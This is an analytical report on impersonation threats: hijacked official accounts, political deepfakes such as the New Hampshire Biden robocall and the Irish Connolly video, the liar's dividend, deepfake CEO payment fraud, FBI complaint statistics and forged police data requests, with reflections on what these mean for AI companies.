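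A false recall could do more harm, since businesses that build on a model might switch to another or shut down a service. They could check whether the model still worked, but this would not expose the hoax if the hijacker said the recall would take effect that night. Most large customers can call someone at the AI company, which is far less trouble than switching unnecessarily, so the most likely result is a few hours of confusion. The long-term harm might be greater if customers later hesitated to act on a real recall of a dangerous model.

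The closest parallel to the SEC case would be a false enforcement action posted from a regulator's account, such as an announcement that an agency had banned the sale of a company's leading model. The company might not know whether this was true, and investors would expect it to object either way, so only the agency could settle the matter. The effect could still be weaker than in 2024, because traders were expecting the bitcoin decision and would be more doubtful about an unexpected ban. Stock exchanges can also halt trading in a company's shares while it responds, whereas nobody could halt bitcoin trading everywhere.

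The SEC's experience suggests that a lab or agency should decide beforehand where its corrections will appear and who will contact the platform. The SEC issued a warning in 15 minutes, while Chesky waited more than a day. Publishing decisions first on an official website also helps, because a hijacker then has to break into two places. Websites can be hacked too, though. In September 2026, researchers from the small security firm Hacktron broke into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, describes the break-in as part of a bug-hunting programme. Digitally signed announcements would let readers check authenticity without relying on the security of the account or the website.

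Takeovers also let an executive who regrets a real post delete it and blame a hacker, a form of the liar's dividend that needs no deepfake. The SEC backed its claim of a takeover with a minute-by-minute timeline and an explanation of the SIM swap, and the conviction later confirmed it. Airbnb declined to comment publicly on Chesky's posts, so Ventresca had to establish the takeover from a source and from messages between Airbnb and X employees. Most people who had already blamed Chesky for the thread would never have seen that evidence.

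## Political deepfakes: the New Hampshire robocall and later elections

Twelve days after hijackers used the SEC's account to announce a false decision, voters in New Hampshire got phone calls in a voice that sounded like President Joe Biden's. Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, used a cloned voice and somebody else's phone number rather than a hijacked account.

The New Hampshire robocall is probably the best-documented political deepfake, because Steve Kramer admitted making the calls and investigators obtained his emails, texts and payment records. Most of the details come from *In the Matter of Steve Kramer* (2024), the order fining him from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies.

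### A voice for $150

On the morning of Saturday 20 January 2024, three days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, Kramer emailed a script to a New Orleans magician who was familiar with AI. The magician used software from ElevenLabs, the company whose voice clones Barrington and colleagues tested, and sent back two versions about 75 minutes later. Kramer's father paid the magician $150.

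The fake Biden told Democrats to save their votes for November and said voting on Tuesday would only help the Republicans elect Donald Trump again. In fact, voting in a primary doesn't stop anyone from voting in the general election. Kramer wrote "malarkey" into the script because it is Biden's catchphrase and, he told investigators, it "gets people's attention".

He chose the phone number with equal care. He wanted one with a New Hampshire area code, which people there are more likely to answer, belonging to someone connected with the campaign to write in Biden, whose name was not on the ballot. In public Federal Election Commission filings, he found a former chair of the state Democratic Party listed as treasurer of a group running that campaign. Biden's long public record had supplied the voice and a catchphrase, and the treasurer's entry in the filings made the call appear to come from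 the campaign.

A company called Voice Broadcasting placed 9,581 calls on Sunday evening. They were due to start at 6:15, and by about 6:17 a confused voter had called the former chair. Kramer's message ended by telling people to ring the displayed number to stop further calls. Faking a caller ID changes only what the recipient's screen shows, so voters could check the message by ringing back and reaching the number's real owner, who knew nothing about it.

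The former chair reported the calls to the state attorney general's office on Monday morning, the day before the vote, and the White House said the same day that the president had not recorded the message.

### How investigators found Kramer

The calls were traced to Kramer, although he had told the magician that nobody could trace them because he had faked the number. Phone companies record which customer handed them each call, and an industry group that traces robocalls can follow those records back whatever number appeared on the screen. The trail led from Lingo Telecom, which first put many of the calls on the phone network, to its customer Life Corporation, then to Voice Broadcasting, which has the same owners as Life, and finally to Kramer. Life answered the FCC's subpoena on 7 February, 17 days after the calls.

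The magician told his story to the press on 23 February, and Kramer publicly accepted responsibility three days later. Kramer said he had wanted to warn people about AI, and at his trial he called the robocall "my one good deed this year", according to Ramer, in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. His conduct makes this explanation hard to believe. Someone staging a demonstration would normally want to explain it soon afterwards, but Kramer stayed silent for weeks, and the magician said Kramer had asked him to delete their emails. Kramer had also worked to get Dean Phillips, one of Biden's challengers, onto the ballot in two other states, though he said the Phillips campaign knew nothing about the calls.

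American phone companies attach a digital signature to caller ID information, with a grade showing how much they know about the caller. The top grade, A, means that the company knows its customer and has verified the customer's connection with the number. Lingo gave an A to 3,978 of the New Hampshire robocalls, according to the FCC's *In the Matter of Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024).

Lingo had served Life for 16 years and had researched it in the past. Life had certified that it would identify its own customers and check their numbers, and Lingo did nothing more to find out whether those customers were allowed to use the number. Like the Federal Reserve staff who relied on the European Central Bank, Lingo knew the intermediary well but had not checked the person behind it. The company agreed to pay $1 million, half of what the FCC had first proposed, and to tighten its checks.

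### The ruling, the fine and the acquittal

On 8 February 2024 the FCC confirmed that existing legal limits on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" also cover AI-generated voices. The FCC had opened its inquiry into AI and robocalls in 2023, so Kramer probably sped up a decision already under discussion, though he has claimed that the rules would never have changed without him.

In September, the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for misleading caller ID. It verified 3,000 of the calls, charged $1,000 for each and doubled the total because of the seriousness of the offence. Kramer would have broken the same law if he had used a human impressionist or no impression at all. The FCC treated the fake Biden voice as evidence that he intended to deceive.

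New Hampshire prosecuted him under its election laws, and in June 2025 a jury acquitted him of 11 felony charges of voter suppression and 11 lesser charges of impersonating a candidate. He argued that the voter suppression law didn't cover the primary because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned it, which made it a meaningless straw poll. His lawyers also argued that the message never named Biden, who was not a declared candidate in that primary. Ramer writes that the jurors apparently agreed, but they did not have to give reasons for their verdict. Both arguments depended on unusual features of that primary, so the verdict is a poor guide to how a jury would treat a fake of a candidate on an ordinary ballot.

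Three voters and the League of Women Voters, a voting rights group, also sued Kramer. In November 2025 a federal judge ordered him to pay each voter $7,500 and banned him from doing the same thing anywhere in the country, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The League of Women Voters says the judgment confirms that he broke the Voting Rights Act, the federal law on robocalls and two state laws. The league's legal director called it a "critical precedent", which is too strong because Kramer didn't appear in court. The judge ruled by default, and future courts are likely to give such a ruling less weight than a contested one.

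Kramer said he would not pay the voters or the FCC. The penalty against Lingo, which carried some of the calls, has been more effective than those against Kramer, who admitted ordering them.

### The Irish candidate who had not withdrawn

On the evening of 21 October 2025, three days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin appeared on Facebook and YouTube. An AI copy of a newsreader from RTÉ, the national broadcaster, announced that Catherine Connolly had left the race, and an AI copy of Connolly confirmed it with regret. A fake political correspondent then said that Friday's vote was cancelled and that Connolly's rival, Heather Humphreys, would become president automatically. On Facebook, the video had almost 30,000 views and nearly 200 shares over almost 12 hours, according to The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential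 race* (2025).

Aidan O'Brien, who studies deepfakes at Dublin City University, called it "exceptionally good". In RTÉ's *Fresh AI concerns after quality of election deepfake*, he explained that the maker had mixed real footage with generated material, copied RTÉ's graphics and set, and pronounced the names correctly. He thought this suggested the maker knew Irish politics well. The deepfake was also more believable because another candidate, Jim Gavin, had stopped campaigning earlier that month, though his name stayed on the ballot.

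But the fake was easy to check. Connolly was taking part in the final television debate while it circulated. Barry Scannell, a lawyer who sits on the Irish government's AI advisory council, found it realistic enough to look for the story on RTÉ's website and other news sites. He then went back to the Facebook page that had posted it, under the account name "RTÉ News AI", and saw that it was AI.

Officials and journalists disagree somewhat about how well the response worked. The Electoral Commission's head, Art O'Leary, told a parliamentary committee that his staff caught the video "within minutes", according to RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*. The commission asked the platforms for an urgent review through contacts agreed in advance. But the video stayed on Facebook for most of the night, and The Irish Times says Meta, Facebook's owner, removed the account after another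 newspaper contacted the company. Both versions could be true if Meta was slow to act on the commission's warning. X kept the video up and said it would label it as manipulated.

O'Brien thought at the time that the platforms had acted fairly quickly. He later helped write a study of the election's official warning system, which lets approved researchers flag content for priority review. According to *EDMO Ireland report examines if tech companies acted* (2026), a summary from his institute, FuJo, the platforms acted on half of the AI-generated items that researchers flagged, and on only 13 of 85 items of electoral disinformation. The Connolly video probably got better treatment because regulators and reporters were calling about it.

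Connolly won with a majority of first-preference votes, according to ODIHR (2026), the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. She had led Humphreys by 38% to 20% in a poll the week before. With a lead that large, she might have won even if the video had hurt her support.

### Fakes that name their maker

On 11 March 2026, during the US midterm campaign, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republican senators, released an online ad under its own name with one of the campaign's most realistic fakes. The ad features an AI copy of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. Dale reports in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico* that the copy talks into the camera for more than a minute, longer than in any of the committee's earlier fakes.

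Deepfake clips show Talarico reading out his old social media posts. PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, found that the posts are real but the clips are fake. After one post about "radicalised white men", the deepfake adds "So true", which makes the old post look like a new boast. The words "AI-generated" appear on screen, according to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*.

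The Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico's words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026) describes the ad as the latest of several in which the committee turned Democrats' online quotes into video. The group Citizens for Sanity posted more AI ads about Talarico in June, and his campaign accused his opponents of "distorting" his likeness.

Kramer wanted voters to trust the fake Biden and do as he said, whereas the Republican committee wanted voters to dislike the fake Talarico, which didn't require anyone to believe he had made the ad. Calling a known number to check would expose Kramer's call, but it wouldn't help against the Talarico ad, which is already labeled as AI-generated. A viewer could understand the label and still come away with the impression of Talarico proudly saying those things.

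### How many, and what for

In 2024 Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed 78 uses of AI in that year's elections around the world, which the magazine Wired had collected. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they judged that half were not meant to deceive. For example, one candidate who had lost his voice openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. For the deceptive half, they estimated that making something similar with actors or ordinary editing software would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each case. They concluded that misinformation depends much more on people's demand for it than on AI.

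Kramer's call supports their point about cost, since a decent impressionist could have recorded it. The Connolly video fits that point less well, because convincing impressions of a candidate and two well-known journalists on a copied news set would have taken real work in 2024 without AI.

The Irish election as a whole fits their view better. *Irish Presidential Election 2025* (2025), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue and a partner group, found 43 election posts containing AI-generated media, most of them low in quality. About six carried a label. Many were crude jokes or attacks, such as a video of the two candidates riding donkeys. The researchers separately counted 172 examples of false or misleading political content. One was an invented quotation attributed to a judge, which did not require AI and got more than 100,000 views on X, over three times the Facebook audience of the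 Connolly video.

The newest American figures are much larger. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found more than 220 ads containing AI-generated material in the 2026 cycle, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026). According to Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026), campaigns had spent that sum by October, after spending almost nothing in the previous cycle, and more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. Franz and Ridout's *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026) gave lower totals earlier that month. It counted only ads from 2026, which may explain part of the gap, but spending probably also rose quickly as the vote approached.

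Most of the spending presumably bought airtime. The figure shows that campaigns were willing to put a lot of money behind AI images, but not that the images were expensive or deceptive. The total can include an ad with one generated picture as well as a fake like the Talarico one.

Descriptions of the ads suggest a mix of deception and caricature. More than 80% came from Republican campaigns or their allies, who used AI to show opponents next to unpopular Democrats such as Hillary Clinton, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) mentions defaced Bibles and a board game with a "Death to America" card. Few viewers would take the board game for a real event, but a picture of a candidate beside Clinton looks like an ordinary news photograph. Without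 an AI disclosure, such a picture may mislead more people than a labeled deepfake of a candidate speaking.

Dale Leal (2026) points out in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that there is no federal regulation of AI in political ads. States have passed their own laws, and Franz and Ridout blame this patchwork for the many ads that don't mention AI.

None of the best-documented midterm fakes attacked a politician over AI legislation, or impersonated an AI company's leader or a campaign group funded by AI companies and investors. Some of the 220 ads may have done so, since news coverage has concentrated on the most striking ones. The nearest earlier case is probably a 2025 fake of Senator Amy Klobuchar, who supports a bill against unauthorised digital copies of people. Someone altered footage of her at a Senate hearing on data privacy so that she appeared to make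 vulgar remarks about a jeans advertisement. The fake did not concern her views on AI, but she then cited it in The New York Times as a reason to pass the bill.

### Votes and policy

Nobody has shown that a deepfake changed the result of an election. Biden won the New Hampshire primary as a write-in candidate by more than 50,000 votes, so he would have won even if each of the 9,581 calls had kept a supporter at home. No one has measured how many people stayed at home because of the calls. It could be zero or a few hundred, and each of them would have lost their vote in the primary.

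People who think deepfakes can swing elections most often cite Slovakia. Shortly before its general election in September 2023, fake audio clips appeared to capture the party leader Michal Šimečka discussing how to rig the vote and raise the price of beer. His party lost, and some people suspected the clips were the reason. But the loss is weak evidence that the clips changed the result, because parties lose elections for many reasons and no one can rerun the vote without the clips.

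The effect on the midterms is also unknown. Researchers could compare areas that saw more AI ads with areas that saw fewer, but campaigns advertise most where the race is closest, which makes the comparison difficult. They would also have to separate the effect of AI from that of an attack ad that would have run anyway with a photograph and a narrator.

There is better evidence that deepfakes have affected policy, by becoming arguments for regulating deepfakes. The New Hampshire calls came 18 days before the FCC's ruling on AI voices and led to a fine, a settlement with stricter checks at Lingo, and a federal lawsuit. Klobuchar used the fake of her to argue for a bill to regulate deepfakes. None of these cases shows the effect most people fear, where a deepfake persuades officials to adopt a policy on some other subject by making them believe something false.

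### When the recording is real

Politicians can also benefit from deepfakes they had no part in, because they can dismiss real evidence as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the term "liar's dividend" for this in a 2019 article. In August 2024, Trump falsely said that a photograph of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport was made with AI. Thousands of people had been there and many had taken their own pictures, so reporters could easily disprove the claim.

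In *The Liar's Dividend* (American Political Science Review), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested how well such denials work. They ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, using real political scandals and invented responses from the politicians involved. In some, the politician suggested that nobody can tell what is true any more, and in others he blamed his opponents and appealed to his supporters' loyalty.

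Both kinds of false denial raised support for the politician among people who had read a written report of the scandal, including people outside his party. Denial also worked better than apologising or staying silent. It did little to sway people who had seen the scandal on video. The researchers found no fall in general trust in the media.

The video result is reassuring but may be out of date, because it predates cheap, good video fakes of named people. Müller and Choong's online game supports this concern for audio, since players in 2026 accepted fewer real recordings as genuine than players in 2021. A survey also measures people's reactions shortly after a denial, whereas in a real scandal reporters keep looking for confirmation for weeks.

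Tesla's lawyers have already tried this defence for Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, who also founded and runs xAI. In 2023 the family of a driver who had died in a Tesla wanted to question Musk about recorded statements he had made on the safety of its driver-assistance system. The lawyers said he could not remember the details and that, like many public figures, he was the subject of many deepfakes, Reuters reported. The judge called the argument deeply troubling, because it would let famous people escape responsibility for anything they said in public, and tentatively ordered Musk to testify.

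Musk had made some of those remarks on stage at a conference. A leader of an AI lab would find it easier to disown a private conversation, for example if an employee leaked an audio clip in which the chief executive says that a new model failed a safety test and that the company will release it anyway. Schiff and her colleagues' results suggest that the executive could deny a leaked message more easily than a video. They compared written reports with video, so their results don't directly show how easily the executive could deny an audio recording.

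Much would depend on who else had evidence. When Russian comedians published their call with OpenAI's staff, the company confirmed that it had happened. Denying it would have been risky, because the comedians had the recording and could have released more of it. The other people in the meeting shown in the leaked clip may all work for the company, and may fear losing their jobs if they contradict its chief executive.

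Even a denial that convinced only some people for a few days could give the company time to release the model before legislators or customers decided whether to object. Calendar entries, call records and the test results could settle the matter much faster than an argument over how the voice sounds. A regulator with the power to demand those records could get them, but a journalist would need another source inside the company.

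## Executive impersonation fraud and business email compromise data

There are better figures for corporate fraud than for any other kind of impersonation, because a company that an impostor persuades to send money can count what it lost. Nobody knows how many voters stayed at home because of the fake Biden robocall.

### The $129 million indictment

On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against three men who, they allege, posed as chief executives and lawyers to steal more than $129 million from companies in the United States and elsewhere. Police arrested Jacob Soall and Sharon Hazan in Spain and Guy Sheetrit in the United Kingdom between June and September, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). The United States has requested their extradition. Lawyers for Soall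 and Sheetrit did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, according to its story on ABC News, *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). The only detailed account of the scheme comes from the prosecutors, and no court has tested the evidence.

According to that account, the group targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half, and often wrote to someone in the accounts department. It sent an email in the chief executive's name asking for help with a confidential transaction. In a phone or video call, the group used AI to copy the executive's voice and sometimes his face. The impersonator then told the employee to contact a lawyer at a large international firm who was supposedly working on the same deal. Another member of the group played the lawyer and told the employee where to send the money.

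*Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Soall, a British citizen, mainly played the lawyers. He allegedly kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call", which included ways to persuade employees not to discuss the matter with colleagues. All three men are also charged with aggravated identity theft, which covers the use of a real person's identity.

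The Justice Department's announcement uses the term "super intelligence" for what news reports call AI. AI researchers usually reserve the term for a system far more capable than any human, but here it means software that copies voices and faces. The announcement names no product and does not explain how the imitation worked, according to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026).

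Prosecutors listed six losses, from $2.7 million at a Rhode Island bank to $11.6 million at a British financial technology company. The other victims were hospital systems in Missouri and California, a mutual fund company in Massachusetts and a pet food company in Florida. Bot Mutiny calculates that the six lost about $31.9 million, which leaves $97 million without a public breakdown.

The six lost an average of $5.3 million. If the other victims lost similar amounts, about two dozen companies paid out of the thousands the group approached, a success rate of around 1% or lower. This is a rough estimate, since the six may not be typical. Most recipients probably ignored the email, refused or checked whether it was genuine. The scheme could still be very profitable, because each success was worth millions.

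People did much of the alleged work, although the prosecutors emphasise AI. One person allegedly played the lawyer from a handwritten script, and others moved the money. Hazan, whom a New York court convicted in 2008 of conspiracy to commit bank fraud, allegedly boasted that he had been laundering money since 1994, long before cloned voices sold for a few dollars.

### Why employees kept quiet

Any of these employees could have asked a colleague whether the deal was real, but the demand for secrecy gave them a reason not to. The demand was believable because companies do keep takeovers and other large deals secret, since an early leak can ruin a negotiation or move a share price. An employee might have worried that asking around would break a rule, and might also have been pleased that the chief executive had chosen them.

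The false lawyer then made the request look as if someone else had confirmed it. An employee who talked to him had heard the same story from two people who seemed to work at different organisations. This resembled two-person approval, but both people belonged to the same group of impostors. The scheme could work only if the employee used the impostors' contact details, since the law firm's published number would have led to the real lawyer.

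Companies that wire millions of dollars usually require a second employee to approve the payment. The published accounts do not explain how the payments got past that step. The second employee may have relied on the first one's assurance that the chief executive had ordered the transfer, or the impostors may have deceived both.

Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Fraudsters allegedly used AI to impersonate CEOs*, a digital security newsletter for journalists, calls pressure to act quickly and quietly a "huge" warning sign and suggests asking whether the organisation normally does things this way. The second test is probably more useful to accounts staff, because genuine deals can be urgent and secret, but chief executives rarely phone accounts clerks to arrange them.

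Accounts of the indictment describe secrecy in more detail than urgency. In this kind of fraud, secrecy stops the employee from asking questions before the payment. Urgency also helps the fraudster afterwards, because a bank can hold stolen money only while it is still in an account. Prosecutors say the money in this case went to accounts in nine countries and the group then converted it to cryptocurrency.

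Accounts staff can send money and are used to doing so on other people's instructions. In a large company they may know the chief executive's voice only from staff meetings, and in experiments even careful listeners often mistook clones for real voices. The executive at an advertising company who refused a similar request was a senior colleague of the man whose voice the fraudsters had copied, which probably made refusing easier.

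### The Arup payments

Arup lost about $25 million in early 2024 to a deepfake impersonation fraud. An employee in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction that claimed to be from the firm's Britain-based chief financial officer. According to the Hong Kong police, the employee suspected phishing but then joined a video call with deepfakes of the finance chief and other colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

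The Arup employee was right to be suspicious at first, but made the mistake of settling the doubt on a call that the fraudsters had arranged, where each additional familiar face made the request seem more credible. The fake colleagues on that call served the same purpose as the fake lawyers in the 2026 indictment. Once a group can fake one participant, it can add a few more with little extra effort, so the number of people who agree on a call is poor evidence that any of them is real.

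Arup's loss was more than twice the largest that the New York prosecutors itemised. The Arup case also suggests that the danger of impersonation doesn't always grow with fame. The fraudsters had to copy several employees, most of them presumably unknown outside the company, to deceive one colleague who would recognise them. Someone trying to deceive an engineer at an AI company could likewise gain more by impersonating her manager than by impersonating a famous chief executive.

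### Complaints to the FBI

The most widely quoted figures on business email compromise come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports from the public and from companies. IC3's definition covers fraud that uses phone numbers and virtual meetings as well as email, provided that the aim is an unauthorised transfer of funds. The schemes against Arup and in the New York indictment would both qualify.

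According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, victims filed 24,768 complaints of business email compromise in 2025 and reported losing $3,046,598,558. Only investment fraud had higher reported losses. The table shows how the figures for business email compromise and government impersonation have changed. The averages are the losses divided by the complaints.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
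| Business email compromise: complaints | 21,489 | 21,442 | 24,768 |
| Business email compromise: losses | $2.95 billion | $2.77 billion | $3.05 billion |
| Business email compromise: average loss | $137,000 | $129,000 | $123,000 |
| Government impersonation: complaints | 14,190 | 17,367 | 32,424 |
| Government impersonation: losses | $394 million | $406 million | $798 million |
| Government impersonation: average loss | $28,000 | $23,000 | $25,000 |

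Mistakenly pairing 2024's 21,442 complaints with 2025's losses would put the average loss per complaint at about $142,000, which is 15% too high.

From 2024 to 2025, complaints rose by about 16% and losses by 10%, so the average loss fell. This may be because more companies started reporting small losses. AI does not appear to have suddenly transformed this crime, though the figures are too coarse to rule out an effect.

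A few thefts in the millions can also pull the average far above what most victims lose. Many victims aren't large companies. The definition of business email compromise includes individuals who deal with businesses that regularly wire money, such as people buying a house. In August 2025, one group of buyers sent more than $449,000 to a fraudster after receiving an email in their lawyers' name.

The FBI's figures count only complaints, so they leave out losses that victims didn't report. *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (beSpacific, 2026) reports a Consumer Federation of America estimate that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, more than seven times what victims reported to the FBI. The federation's estimates for cryptocurrency and AI-enabled fraud are also about seven times the FBI's figures, which suggests that it multiplied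 everything by roughly the same number. If so, its estimates add no information about how much of the fraud involves AI.

### How much of it involves AI

The 2025 report was the first in the series to count AI-related complaints separately, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, so there are no earlier counts to compare with. The FBI received 22,364 such complaints across all types of crime, about 2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all losses.

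Business email compromise made up very little of this. In 135 complaints, the losses linked to AI came to $30 million, about 1% of all losses from business email compromise. The average loss was about $224,000, nearly twice the average for all business email compromise. Impostors who use AI may aim at larger payments, or companies may investigate large thefts more thoroughly and so be more likely to notice AI. With so few complaints, one or two big cases could also have raised the average.

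The 1% is probably too low, partly because the FBI applies the label only when a complaint mentions AI, and victims often don't notice that AI was used. The FBI's tables also don't list about 8,900 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints, with $95 million in losses, under any particular crime. Some of these may have been business email compromise, but even if all $95 million came from it, AI's share would rise only to about 4%.

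The New York indictment is better evidence of an undercount. The alleged scheme took more than four times the FBI's 2025 total for AI-related business email compromise. Its five itemised American victims lost $20.4 million, two-thirds of the FBI's total. The figures don't strictly conflict, because the thefts ran from 2024 to 2026 and some victims were abroad. But it would be surprising if one group had accounted for most of the country's AI-assisted business email compromise, so the FBI is probably missing some.

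The FBI makes a similar argument about investment fraud, saying the gap between the AI-linked losses and the $8.6 billion total shows that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That is possible, but the gap would also exist if most fraudsters didn't use AI.

The label can also overcount, because a complaint about a fake investment in an AI company mentions AI whether or not the fraudster used it. This may partly explain why 7% of investment fraud losses carry the label, compared with only 1% of business email compromise losses.

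For business email compromise, the size of the undercount probably depends on how the impostor used AI. If a clerk pays a false invoice after a call in the chief executive's voice, and the real executive later denies calling, the clerk knows that somebody imitated him and has good reason to mention AI. If the request came by email, the executive's denial doesn't show whether a person or a language model wrote it. The FBI's 1% is therefore a better guide to cloned voices and faces than to AI-written emails, which could be common without appearing in the figures.

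Victims would have to overlook AI about 49 times out of 50 for its true share of business email compromise to reach half. That is conceivable for email but seems unlikely for voice and video, so most business email compromise probably still works without a deepfake.

Impersonation fraud can succeed without voice cloning. USAID OIG's *12 Indicted in Multi-Million Dollar Business Email Compromise Scheme*, from the inspector general of the US Agency for International Development, describes an indictment in which the defendants allegedly broke into victims' computer systems and read their email to find upcoming payments and learn their contacts, accounts and business habits. The indictment says they then posed as colleagues or suppliers, writing from addresses that differed slightly from real ones. An impostor who has read the correspondence knows which invoice is due and who usually approves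 it, so a cloned voice would add little.

### Freezing stolen money

The FBI set up its Recovery Asset Team in 2018 to ask banks to freeze money stolen through payment fraud before fraudsters can move it. In 2025 the team acted on 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion in attempted theft, and banks froze $679 million of it, or 58%. About $172 million of that was in 326 international cases.

Two of the team's 2025 cases were connected. In March, an elderly buyer in Missouri received an email impersonating the company handling a property sale and sent more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The team had the account frozen and learned that its owner was also a scam victim, who had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong.

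In April, a city government in Oregon reported that it had lost over $6 million. The team found that the money had gone to the account used in the earlier fraud. The receiving bank already knew about that fraud and contacted the sending bank, which recalled the transfer. The earlier victim's complaint had helped to save four times as much for the city.

The 58% applies only to the cases that the team took up, and some victims report too late or not at all. It also covers crimes other than business email compromise. Business email compromise used to account for most of the team's work, but tech support scams and bank account takeovers grew in 2025. The $679 million was about 3% of all losses victims reported that year, and freezing a payment does not by itself return the money to the victim.

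Fraudsters leave banks less time to act when they convert the money into cryptocurrency as soon as it arrives, as the New York defendants allegedly did. According to Bot Mutiny, the Justice Department's announcement does not mention whether anyone recovered any of the $129 million.

### Government impersonation

Complaints of government impersonation rose by 87% in 2025 to 32,424, and losses almost doubled to $798 million. This is a much sharper increase than for business email compromise, but the typical victim was probably an ordinary person phoned by a false official, often from a call centre abroad. In December 2025, Indian police working with the FBI arrested six people in Noida whose network had allegedly deceived more than 600 Americans, in some cases by posing as the Drug Enforcement Administration or the Social Security Administration. Victims had reported losing over $48.7 million.

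Only 260 government impersonation complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $7.1 million, less than 1% of the total. Conventional phone calls appear to account for most of the growth, though the same undercounting applies.

The FBI defines this crime as impersonating an official "to collect or extort money", so the person who left voicemails for foreign ministers in Marco Rubio's name would fall outside it unless they asked for money. The FBI mentions its warning about the impersonation of senior officials alongside the $798 million, but that total doesn't measure how often someone poses as a cabinet member or what they learn by doing so.

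### Fraud data as a guide to AI governance

These methods would work in an AI company. Impostors in the payment cases looked for an employee who could carry out an order, gave the order in a superior's name, asked for secrecy and produced a second person to support it. An engineer who can change a model's settings is in much the same position as an accounts clerk who can make payments. AI companies also keep release dates and test results confidential, so a request to keep an order from the rest of the team might sound routine. Someone posing as a regulator or outside safety evaluator could support the order, as the supposed lawyer did in the payment cases.

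The success rates are much harder to transfer to AI labs. Thousands of companies make large payments every day, so fraudsters can fail with almost all of them and still make money. Only a few companies release the most advanced AI models, so a group that wants something from one of them has few other targets if it fails. It would have more reason to prepare carefully, as the hackers who posed as Lynne Parker did, and to use an expensive deepfake where a thief would settle for a lookalike address. The FBI's figure of 1% is therefore weak evidence about which tools such a group would choose.

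The figures also measure non-financial harm poorly. Phishing and spoofing was the largest category in 2025, with 191,561 complaints, but the average reported loss was only about $1,100. If one of the AI policy experts had lost a login to the hackers and reported it to the FBI, the case would probably have gone into this category with a loss of zero, even if the mailbox held a draft of an export control rule.

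Employment fraud is even more relevant to AI companies. The FBI received 691 complaints about it that mentioned AI, and warns that some job applicants may use deepfake voices in online interviews. Losses were almost $13 million, which the FBI doesn't consider significant because the applicants usually appear to want access to private computer networks. It also reports that North Korean IT workers who got jobs at American and other companies under false pretences have copied proprietary data. If a lab hired one, it could lose its most valuable research but report only the person's salary as a loss.

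The FBI acknowledges a similar gap for ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Companies reported only $32 million in ransomware losses in 2025, a total the FBI calls artificially low. It usually leaves out lost business, staff time and repair costs. An AI company that halted a release for a week because of a false order would suffer mostly these uncounted losses.

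Companies usually discover that they have wired money to a thief when a supplier complains or the accounts don't balance. When a company tells an impostor a secret, nothing goes missing, so it may never find out. Staff who changed a decision after hearing from a false official might remember it as an ordinary change of mind. The absence of known cases at AI companies is therefore much weaker evidence that none have occurred than a similar absence would be in banking.

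Stolen information can't be frozen in an account and returned to its owner, as stolen money sometimes can. A quick warning still helps, because a lab that knows a competitor has seen its plans can change them. Some decisions can also be reversed. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), other people will keep their copies.

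The FBI has complaint figures partly because fraud victims can benefit from reporting quickly, as the city in Oregon did. A company whose staff have told a stranger about an internal dispute, as OpenAI's did, has little reason to report it and could be embarrassed by doing so.

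## Forged police demands to technology companies

Hackers have sent false police demands to large technology companies since at least 2021, and some of the companies handed over customers' personal data. These demands are harder to check than a false order from the chief executive, because the person who could expose them works outside the company.

In the United States, police normally need a warrant or a subpoena to find out who owns a social media account. Large online companies have departments that handle these demands, and they usually comply if the documents are in order and the email comes from a real police domain (Krebs on Security, 2022). When someone is in danger of death or serious harm, police can instead send an emergency data request, which needs no court order. The company must then judge quickly whether the request is genuine. Companies generally have no legal duty to answer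 emergency requests but do so as a sign of good faith, according to Malwarebytes' *Hackers fool major tech companies into handing over data* (2022).

A warrant works a little like two-person approval, because a judge has to agree with the officer. The emergency procedure skips this step because finding a judge takes time.

### Data for a false emergency

The forgers wrote from real police and government email accounts that they or other hackers had compromised. They claimed that innocent people would probably suffer or die unless the company sent the data at once.

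The chat service Discord received one of these requests in early 2022 and handed over the internet addresses used by accounts linked to the phone number of an 18-year-old in Indiana. Discord told Krebs on Security that it had confirmed the request came from a legitimate police account and learned only later that someone had compromised the account.

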